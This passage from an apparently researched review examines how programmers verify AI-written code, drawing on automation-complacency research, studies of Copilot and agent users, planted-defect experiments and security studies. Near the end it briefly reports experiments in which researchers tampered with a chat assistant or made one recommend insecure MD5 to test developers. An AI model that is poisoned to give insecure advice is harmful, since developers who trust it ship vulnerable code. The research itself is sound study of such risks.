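The calculation assumes that the programmer can recognise a success, which is impossible when defects are silent. It also assumes that the tool's error rate stays the same. A new model or an unfamiliar kind of task can change that rate, so occasional checks are sensible even after a very long run of good results.

The older experiments do not settle the matter. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's constant-reliability condition included people whose automation was constantly poor. They had good reason to watch it closely, which is a problem for the view that people simply adjust to how reliable a system is. Skitka's students could have checked an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. But they were earning course credit and a mistake had almost no consequences for them, while a pilot or a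 programmer with customers has more to lose.

### Predictions for programming

The research suggests five patterns to look for when people use AI coding tools.

1. Programmers will check less after a run of successes. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, some AI users already described doing this. A fair test would keep the difficulty of the tasks constant and count the diagnostic tests that programmers run, since scrolling and rerunning an example can continue out of habit.

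2. A visible failure will revive checking, but only briefly. The evidence for the revival is better than the evidence that it is brief, because the 1993 experiment changed reliability at regular intervals and did not follow people after a single failure. The calculation above offers a standard for comparison. After ten successes and one failure, the estimated chance of an error rises from 8% to 15%, and it takes another 11 successes to bring it back to 8%. Programmers who relax after one or two good results are forgetting the failure too quickly.

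3. Experience will give only weak protection against reduced checking. It may still help programmers find the defect once they look, because they know which inputs tend to cause trouble. A study that records only how many defects people catch would mix the two effects together.

4. Programmers will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. This could cancel some of the benefit of a better model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors fall from 20 in every 100 changes to 5, while the share that programmers catch falls from 80% to 20%. Four errors get through in either case.

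5. Programmers will accept more wrong code when it is harder to verify, even if they are doing nothing else at the time. The prescribing experiment makes this prediction less certain than it would be from Lyell and Coiera's review alone.

A programmer who used time sensibly would also fit the first, second and fourth predictions to some extent. These patterns would therefore not be enough to show complacency without some estimate of how much time the checks take and how much harm the errors would have done.

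### How code differs from a cockpit display

In Skitka's experiments, an abnormal gauge reading returned to normal after ten seconds, whether or not the student had noticed it. A programmer, however, can usually come back later and run the same function on the same input again, so they may still catch an error they missed during a brief lapse of attention. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display also applies less directly to someone who reads a finished change than to someone who supervises an agent as it works.

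A programmer can also test code on situations that have not yet occurred. Giving a billing function a charge and an equal refund takes a few seconds, whereas a pilot cannot safely cause an engine fault in flight to check the warning light. The test can then run automatically after every later change, serving as one of the alarms that Bainbridge recommended. It is not subject to fatigue, but it detects only the kinds of error that somebody thought of.

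Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it, which weakens Bainbridge's point about operators who cannot match the computer. Someone who could not write a fast sorting routine can still see whether a list of prices is in order and whether any are missing. But programmers can check a result this way only if they know what a correct one looks like. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, whereas a programmer often has to work out the correct answer and may have no independent source for it.

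Version control stores earlier versions of the code, so a programmer can undo a bad change. This reduces the harm from an error and can justify lighter checking. But someone has to discover the error first, and restoring the earlier code does not undo effects such as incorrect invoices that have already been sent.

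## How do programmers check AI code in everyday work?

If plausibility is programmers' default test, they accept AI-written code that looks right or runs cleanly unless something makes them look further. Observations, interviews and surveys of programmers support only part of that claim. These studies describe programmers' habits, but measuring how many defects programmers miss requires code whose errors researchers already know.

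### Quick matches and slow checks

In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers, mostly academics, use an early version of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. The programmers worked in two ways. In *acceleration*, programmers already know what they want to write and use the tool to write it faster. In *exploration*, they are unsure how to proceed and use the tool to find an approach.

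Programmers who were accelerating judged suggestions by quick "pattern matching", looking for the function names, variable names and control structures (such as loops) that they expected. One trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to the code they had pictured. Another immediately rejected a loop because they wanted a recursive function (one that calls itself).

Judging by appearance this way isn't always a mistake. If a programmer has an exact line in mind and the suggestion matches it character for character, accepting it is no riskier than typing it. It is riskier to accept a suggestion when only its general shape matches. Someone who expected two loops and a swap would have found them in the `sort_prices` function, even though its comparison was the wrong way round.

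Programmers who were exploring checked more deliberately. They read suggestions line by line, looked up documentation, ran the code, and used type checkers, which warn when code uses the wrong kind of data. One wrote test cases for a function that Copilot had suggested. Copilot could also show up to ten alternative suggestions at once, and some programmers grew more confident when the same function call kept appearing in them. One who had never used the library was "pretty confident" for this reason. This repetition was much weaker evidence than the other checks, because all the suggestions came from the same model.

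Barke and colleagues also timed the checks and were surprised to find that running code took up a larger share of checking time in acceleration than in exploration. A quick match may therefore not have been the only check in acceleration. They suggest that exploratory code is often too incomplete to run, and that reading it carefully takes so long that other checks make up a smaller share of the time. The programmers spent the most time running code on a task that drew charts, rather than on the one that came with a test case. The researchers guess that this is because visual output is easy and exciting to inspect.

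### Accepting first and checking afterwards

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Each worked on an assigned task for about 12 minutes on average, then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Thinking about or verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity. Writing new functionality took 14.1%, and debugging or testing took 11.3%.

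The 22.4% is a rough measure of verification. It includes time programmers spent deciding whether a suggestion was useful, and it leaves out time they spent running tests, which they labelled as debugging or testing.

Sometimes the programmers accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to return to it later. Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, so some people accepted the code to see it with syntax highlighting. Others accepted it while they waited for the rest of the code. For example, if Copilot suggests a line that calls a function named `cost` before suggesting the function itself, the programmer can't check much yet.

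The programmers checked 53.2% of these deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them. Some programmers may have checked the other 46.8% later, and others may never have checked them. When Mozannar and colleagues included the time spent on these immediate checks, the average verification time for a deferred suggestion rose from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds. Programmers were more likely to edit a suggestion if they had deferred checking it (53%) than if they had checked it first (18%). Accepting a suggestion is therefore poor evidence that a programmer believes the code is correct, and a tool's acceptance rate includes some code that people still intend to check or change.

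### What developers say they do

Newer editors offer *next edit suggestions*, which predict the programmer's next change. That change may be elsewhere in the file or in another file, and the programmer can accept one change after another by pressing Tab. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people about these suggestions and kept 269 usable responses out of 385. Nearly two-thirds came from professional developers and the rest from students and hobbyists.

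Only 28.6% said they always review the suggested code thoroughly, while 32.0% said they skim it or rarely examine it. More than half (55.0%) accept suggestions because the code looks "clean", and 37.9% accept code without reviewing it to avoid typing something long or complex. The 55.0% figure is the most direct support in these surveys for the idea that programmers judge by plausibility. It does not measure how often they do so, or whether they run the code afterwards, as many of the Copilot users probably did.

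The survey also suggests that programmers who check AI code tend to focus on its logic more than its security. When checking, 57.2% concentrate on whether the code's logic does what it should, 14.9% rely only on running standard tests, and 12.3% explicitly check security. Yet 81.1% had seen insecure suggestions from these tools. A login function can accept the right password and reject the wrong one but still store every password unencrypted, and checking only what it does for the user would miss that flaw.

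The 12.3% may underestimate how many people ever check security. The three shares add up to 84.4%, so the question may have allowed only one answer, and someone who mainly checks logic may sometimes check security too. But about a third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so a more typical group of programmers might give security even less attention.

In Sonar's 2026 survey of developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always check it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). These answers can be consistent, because a developer who checks nine changes out of ten may still doubt AI code but would not be among the 48%. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits from concern about unverified AI output.

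### Running the code more often than reading it

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked people who program for their research to describe one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. They collected the answers in July and August 2025, mostly from US universities, where ChatGPT was by far the most common tool. The table gives the share of 506 answers that mentioned each check, and an answer could mention several.

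| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the subject, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Unit tests or another test suite | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
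| Asking another person to check | 2.0% |

In short written answers, 19.4% of these programmers mentioned reading the code. More of them probably read at least some of it, since short answers leave things out. Still, they mentioned running the code 2.7 times as often as reading it, so they seem to care more about whether it behaves plausibly than whether it looks plausible.

How much running the code reveals depends on what the programmer looks for. O'Brien and colleagues counted an account as "running the code" even if the person had only checked that it produced no errors, and they put phrases such as "I tested it" in the same group. A run without errors can be very weak evidence that code is correct. Suppose a scientist has measurements of 2, 8 and 5 for samples A, B and C, and asks for code that joins them to a table of sample details. If that table lists sample B twice, the joined table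 will contain B's measurement twice, and the average will be 5.75 instead of 5. The code runs, and 5.75 looks as reasonable as 5. Counting the rows would expose the error, because there would be four instead of three. Preparing data, which includes joins like this one, was the most common task in the accounts.

Programmers are even more likely to trust code when it produces a chart. Of the 100 accounts about visualisation, 56 mentioned looking at the resulting chart, and one person called such output "literally visually validated". Looking is enough to check that a line is thicker or a colour has changed, but not that the code calculated the values correctly, because a chart of the wrong averages can look as good as one of the right averages.

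Debugging has a similar problem. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, the programmer's only check was to run the code, usually to see whether the original error had gone away. Such a run shows only whether the error message still appears. The `load_refunds` function that returned an empty list for a damaged file would have passed this check.

Some of the scientists checked code much more effectively, though they wrote no formal tests. One ran the code on two small data files whose right answers were easy to work out. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result. Both checks could have exposed a wrong calculation, so the 2.8% figure for test suites understates how many people looked for evidence that could distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

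O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable association between people's confidence in their evaluation and the kinds of check they reported, or how many kinds they reported. Confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could do the task alone. More experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations but did not report different checks, which fits the prediction from automation research that experience gives only weak protection. However, the number of kinds of check is a crude measure of their quality, since one comparison with a known result can be more useful than several quick looks.

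### Checking the work of agents

Programmers who use agents often see the code only after the agent has run it, so they learn less from seeing it run without errors. Many more programmers now work this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

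In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent, Cline, to write a script that would find a particular spreadsheet in a folder and copy data from it into a new one. The engineers, whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten, put most of their effort in at the start. Three of them read the agent's plan carefully. While it wrote and ran the code, two looked away from the screen, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that."

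The four engineers considered the task finished once the new spreadsheet looked right. Only one looked further, after noticing inconsistencies in the output, and he gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was correct. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did.

Four people doing one assigned task can show that this happens but not how common it is. Someone who forgets the number of functions has not necessarily missed a defect. Opening the new spreadsheet was a reasonable way to check whether the script had worked on that folder, and perhaps a sufficient one if nobody was going to use the script again. But it would not have shown what the script does when two spreadsheets match the description.

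Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Many had divided the work into small tasks, which made the results easier to review and left less to watch.

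The developers still found reviewing hard. They described their understanding of the agent's code as shallow because they hadn't written it, and whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else. To save effort, they used rules of thumb, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct and assuming that if the agent's plan was good, its work was too.

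Reading an agent's plan helps developers catch some errors but not others. If a developer asks for a member's balance and the plan never mentions refunds, the developer can spot the omission before the agent writes any code. But if the plan says "subtract refunds", it doesn't show whether the agent will actually subtract them. Still, reading plans addresses a common problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, the most frequent reason they gave.

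Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026. To review code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs (the lines that a change adds and removes), and 38% relied on automated tests. These developers seem to rely more on reading code than the scientists did. Part of the difference may come from the survey method, because people tick more items on a list than they mention in their own words. Another possible reason is that professional developers routinely review one another's diffs.

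Developers can inspect a diff without fully understanding it. About half of the developers (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write. Half also said that they sometimes approve code they know they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which is different from being misled by tidy code.

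Developers also have to approve some of an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a file with passwords in it. An action can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a code review would not reveal it. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible, but 21% of all respondents often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

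### Professionals who keep close control

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) argues that experienced developers do not practise "vibe coding", which means trusting the AI instead of carefully reviewing its code. The researchers watched 13 developers use agents on tasks of their own choosing and surveyed another 99. All 112 had at least three years of professional experience.

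Nine of the 13 developers, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily review the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output instead, and two of them rejected extra software packages that the agent proposed installing. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

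This is good evidence that close control is possible in real work, but 45 minutes of work watched by researchers is a poor sample of how developers ordinarily behave. The developers had to think aloud and answer questions about their work, which probably made them more careful.

The three developers with unfamiliar tasks also differ from the Copilot users of 2022, who read code more closely when they were unsure what to do. The amount of code may explain the difference. Someone can study a ten-line suggestion that uses an unfamiliar library, but an agent may change several files at once, which makes watching what the program does much quicker than reading the code. This is tentative because it rests on only three people.

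Studies of agent users' preferences are consistent with Huang and colleagues' observations. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and found that most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf. These preferences show how much control developers want to keep, but not how carefully they check the code, since a developer who insists on approving every change can still approve it after a glance.

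### Is plausibility really the default?

Estimates of how many people check carefully depend heavily on the question and the sample.

| Source | People | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 269 developers, students and hobbyists | Always review suggestions thoroughly | 28.6% |
| Sonar | Developers | Always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 agent users | Carefully review most or all agent code | 52% |
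| Huang and colleagues | 13 experienced developers, observed | Carefully reviewed every change | 9 of 13 |

A programmer who reviews four out of five changes would count toward Wu and colleagues' 52% but not toward the 28.6%, so the difference is not evidence that agent users are more careful. People may also exaggerate their diligence, so the true shares could be lower.

The evidence suggests that programmers fall back on plausibility when checking becomes difficult. One of the scientists wrote that the longer they work on a piece of code and the more complicated it gets, the less they read it and the more they just run it. Half of the agent users approve code they do not fully understand when the alternative would take too long. But none of the figures above shows that most programmers normally accept code on its appearance alone. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, the group who skim or rarely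 look is only slightly larger than the group who always review thoroughly, and the remaining 39.4% are somewhere in between.

Some programmers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues sensibly checked code lightly only where errors would do little harm. One developer who worked on larger systems read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

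Wu and colleagues' results are less reassuring. The researchers asked developers how much independence they give agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. For six of the seven types of agent action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving the action without close review more often than the other developers did.

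This does not prove that developers check carelessly where it matters most. They can let an agent work independently and still check its work, and those on safety-critical projects may use agents in closed test environments where a bad command does little damage. Most of the variation (70.3%) remains unexplained, and some of it could come from individual developers adjusting to particular tasks. But if developers mainly adjusted their supervision to the kind of work, the type of activity should have made more difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tools may be partly responsible, because many agents apply permissions to a whole session or project. A developer who relaxes them for a harmless task may then keep the same settings for a risky one.

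## How often do programmers miss defects in code that looks right?

Programmers can report in surveys how carefully they check code, but not what they overlook. To measure that, Dissanayake and colleagues decided in advance what a coding agent would produce. They gave 36 people, aged 19 to 35, six short Python tasks each. In each task, the agent wrote a single function.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the task's automatic checks. In the remaining two, it failed those checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed the checks, but the researchers warned them at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality.

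Participants readily noticed the visible failures but missed most of the silent ones. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect cases with usable results and handed over code that was still wrong in the other 43.

### The refund defect

In the task called BILLING, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. A simplified version for a single member might look like this:

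```python
def balance(charges):
    total = 0
    for status, amount in charges:
        if status == "approved":
            total += amount
    return total
```

The code is short and tidy, and a reader will notice the problem only by looking for the missing subtraction. Three tests show how much the result depends on the input.

| Charges | Correct balance | Balance from this code |
|---|---|---|
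| Approved 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved 40, cancelled 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved 40, refund 40 | 0 | 40 |

Only the test with the equal refund exposes the defect.

### Where the checking broke down

The researchers used logs of prompts, test runs and edits to work out how far each of the 71 cases got.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
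| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 | 56% |
| Evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28 in all.

Most participants were willing to check the code, but many didn't have a particular mistake in mind to check for. In 29 of the 43 failures, they didn't test any risk specific to the task. In 23 of those cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for, and in the other six they relied on the required checks alone. When participants did test a risk specific to the task, 35 of 40 cases produced evidence that could expose the defect.

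One participant ran the supplied tests and the required check, and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the requirements mentioned mixed upper and lower case, but the supplied example didn't include any. They tried a mixed-case input and the code failed.

In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what the output meant. In the billing task, for example, a programmer might try the charge with the equal refund, see 40, and accept it because they had not worked out beforehand that the answer should be zero. In four other cases, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

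These counts depend on the researchers' judgement of what each participant was trying to find out. Careful reading leaves little trace in a log, so some checks that look generic may have involved more thought than the researchers could see.

### Why 39% is not a general rate

Detection varied enormously between tasks, while average confidence hardly varied at all.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
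|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| ATTENDANCE | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| EQUIPMENT | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| WAITLIST | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| TAGS | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
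| BILLING | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In CONFLICTS, the function should merge classes in the same room only if their times overlap. The agent's code compared the times with `<=` where it needed `<`, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. Tests with clearly overlapping or clearly separate classes would pass. The wrong comparison may have looked familiar, because intervals that touch count as overlapping in a common textbook version of this exercise.

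The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose. The overall rate might have been near 75% if all six had been like the one in BILLING, or near 8% if they had all been like the one in CONFLICTS. There is no reason to expect a current agent's mistakes to have the same mixture.

Real work also differs from the experiment in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A change to a large program is harder to understand than one short function. But programmers at work often know what their product should do and have more at stake. One participant said the experiment's tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort. However, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. If people check less when errors are rare, as automation research predicts, they may catch a smaller share of errors from an agent that is usually right.

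### Confident and wrong

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where the defect remained. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Using these ratings to choose which code to recheck would have been little better than choosing at random.

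The ratings also suggest that most of these participants believed they had checked enough. If they had checked lightly because they thought saving ten minutes was worth some risk of error, they should have been less sure that the code was right.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so another five minutes of checking would not necessarily have exposed the defects they missed.

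Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. But finding a bug gives people good reason to feel thorough, so this rating might be less useful as a warning before they hand over the code.

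### Learning from results

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round. They then saw how their three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%).

Participants made an extra check in about nine in ten cases in both rounds, so they did not check more often in the second. They aimed a check at a task-specific risk in 63% of cases, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. Only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, so there is stronger evidence that participants got better at understanding what they saw than that they chose better tests.

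Every participant received the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. The feedback may also have led participants to expect tricks. One who had failed a task without knowing it concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work seldom learn of a silent defect so quickly. Even after the feedback, participants missed nearly half of the silent defects, and their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

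### After a visible failure

According to research on automation complacency, a visible failure should make people check more for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers describe the result as suggestive, not conclusive.

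A fading memory of the failure would not fully explain the pattern. If the effect had worn off, detection should have returned to its usual level of about 39%, the share of silent defects participants fixed when these came before the visible failure in a round. One in 11 is far lower. The correct task may have reassured people so much that they checked less than they had at the start, or these six people may have been unusually poor at finding defects. The 39% is also an imperfect baseline, because each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds and so had already seen a visible failure by the second.

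### Gaze, heart rate and typing

Participants wore glasses that recorded their eye movements. When people look at code, their eyes rest briefly on one spot (a *fixation*) and then jump to another (a *saccade*). In cases where participants corrected the defect, they made fewer fixations per minute (147 against 167) and fewer saccades (169 against 197) than in cases where they did not, and the saccades were shorter. This could mean that they were reading more calmly and with more concentration.

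The pattern did not hold among the 16 people who had fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Their saccades did not differ reliably between the two tasks, and they made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded, the opposite of the overall result. The overall difference therefore probably has more to do with which people found defects than with how people look at code when they check it well.

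None of the heart and breathing measures that a watch recorded reliably distinguished correct code from defective code, or defects that participants fixed from those they missed. Participants' bodily arousal declined over the session.

Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, while their typing speed and cursor movements were similar in both cases. The researchers suggest that participants may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs when they weren't typing. They could also have spent some of that time waiting for the agent to repair the defect. Either way, visible activity would be a poor way for a manager to judge diligence.

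### Wrong suggestions in code completion

Programmers using code completion make many small decisions instead of one large one. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line at a time and occasionally offers a line that doesn't fit. For example, a student who needs `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one. Students who accepted such a line failed what the researchers call an attention check. The researchers analysed the sessions of 55 students in an introductory Java course, none of whom knew in advance about the wrong lines.

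Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key failed many more of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because accepting a planted line counts as failing a check. If one student accepts 80% of suggestions at random and another accepts 20%, and neither reads them, they will fail about 80% and 20% of the checks even though they are equally inattentive. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that frequent Tab users don't read what they accept.

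A better measure would compare how often each student accepts suitable lines with how often they accept planted ones. Accepting 80% of the suitable lines and 10% of the planted ones would show that a student is reading the lines, while accepting 80% of both would not.

Failing the attention checks was also only weakly correlated (−0.17) with the number of tests a student's finished program passed. Students who ran their code more often did slightly better on the task but also tended to fail more checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and then ran the code to see whether it worked, as some Copilot users do. A student who accepted `count--` and corrected it two minutes later would fail the check, even though the error was no longer in the program.

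### Does AI make programmers miss more?

Everyone in both experiments had an AI tool, so neither experiment shows whether AI led people to leave more defects in their code. A programmer who wrote the billing function by hand might also forget the refunds. Several experiments on security do include a group without AI. They are also a good test of checking, because a program with a serious security flaw can often work perfectly for every honest user.

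The best-known study is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Most of its 47 participants were students, and 33 of the 47 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model. On four of the five tasks, the group with AI gave secure answers less often than the group without it. In a database task, 36% of those with AI wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of those without it.

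Another task was to write a function that opens files only from a folder named `/safedir`. The assistant often suggested checking that the path began with `/safedir`. That check blocks `/passwords.txt` but allows `/safedir/../passwords.txt`, which leads to the same file because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A programmer who tries one allowed file and one obviously forbidden file will see the right result both times.

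On every task, people with AI were also more inclined on average to believe their answer was secure. One received code for signing messages, added a missing import after an error message, wrote tests for correctness and submitted the code once the tests passed. The code was insecure, and the tests did not cover security.

This experiment shaped much of the later discussion, but its evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Only 14 people worked without AI, so a few different answers could have changed the percentages substantially. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment also tested Codex, which is long out of date.

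### Contrary results

By contrast, an experiment with 58 students in the same period found that those with AI produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) recalls that the experiment was run because a model's raw output can differ greatly from the code a person ships after working with the model. Jost and colleagues also describe a small study of Copilot in which AI users wrote more secure code on the harder of two tasks and did no worse on the easier one.

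Jost and colleagues then ran their own, larger experiment. They asked 159 developers, including freelancers, to build a small website with user accounts and to pay attention to security. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version, and a third worked without AI. On a security scale from 0 to 5, the working solutions averaged 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI. The differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment found no evidence that AI made the code less secure.

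The averages don't show how the results varied by type of flaw. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with AI. But around 95% of each group left the site open to forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user never intended. AI seems to have helped developers avoid a well-known flaw, but not one they tend to overlook anyway.

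In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professionals attempted one Java task with Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 people wrote working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 solutions worked, but none checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server. Without this check, an attacker can present a certificate for a different server and read the traffic. An ordinary test doesn't detect the missing check, because the connection succeeds either way.

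Few of the professionals noticed. After each task, they rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely, and only 11 of the 88 ratings expressed disagreement. Eight of those 11 came from people working without Copilot and three from people using it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Copilot may have made them slightly more overconfident, but most of the overconfidence was there without it.

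### Working code first

Programmers may miss security flaws, with or without AI, partly because they are not looking for them. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*. They had 80 freelance developers write code to register new users, and asked half of them to store passwords securely. Of the 40 who were not asked, 32 at first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, compared with nine of the 40 who were.

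Asking developers to use AI did not help by itself. When researchers asked 20 developers to use AI without mentioning security, 17 stored passwords in plain text, compared with 15 of the 20 who received no instructions.

Within the group that received both requests, developers who used AI scored higher for security than those who did not. Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI improved security when they asked for security. However, the developers decided whether to follow the instruction to use AI. Six of the seven who did not follow it also stored passwords in plain text, so some of them may have paid little attention to the instructions.

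Six developers left passwords unprotected even after the researchers sent the work back and asked for secure storage. Their code only converted the passwords to Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse, but they generally believed the passwords were already safe. Four of the six reported using no AI, so this misplaced confidence did not depend on an AI assistant.

This habit is older than AI assistants. In an earlier experiment that Yardim and colleagues used as their model, none of the computer science students stored passwords securely unless the researchers asked them to. *Insecure by design?*, a 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues from the University of Regensburg and other institutions, argues that developers often accept AI-written code as long as it compiles and produces the expected result. The experiments support this description, but the paper reports no experiment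 of its own, and much of the behaviour it describes also occurs without AI.

Bad suggestions can still lead programmers to write insecure code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* reports an experiment with 30 professional developers, in which those using a chat assistant that the researchers had tampered with were more likely to include insecure code than those using a completion tool. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave some of 76 freelancers an assistant that recommended MD5, an outdated method of protecting passwords. Even among those who received a notice that the AI's recommendations were insecure, 32% accepted a weak suggestion, often with confidence. Neither experiment shows how often current assistants give bad advice.

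### How much expertise helps

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves better at Python found more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the advanced group's figure means about eight defects out of 14. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that using a tool often does not by itself teach people to find its mistakes.

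Expertise mattered less in the security experiments. In Jost and colleagues' study, developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code, but the correlation was only 0.2. Those who reported security experience scored slightly lower than those who did not (1.95 against 2.20), though the difference was not statistically significant.

The kind of defect may explain why expertise mattered more in one experiment than in the others. Each silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted broke a rule in the task description, so a skilled programmer could find it by comparing the code with the description. By contrast, a request for an encrypted connection need not mention the server's certificate. A developer who has never learned the risk of leaving the certificate unchecked will not test for it, even after years of writing Java.

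Developers who know about a risk do not always act on it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them use an AI tool on security-related tasks. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompts, though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. Years of experience before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how secure the result was. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, one professional asked Copilot for a security review, received useful advice about storing credentials, and finished the task without following it.

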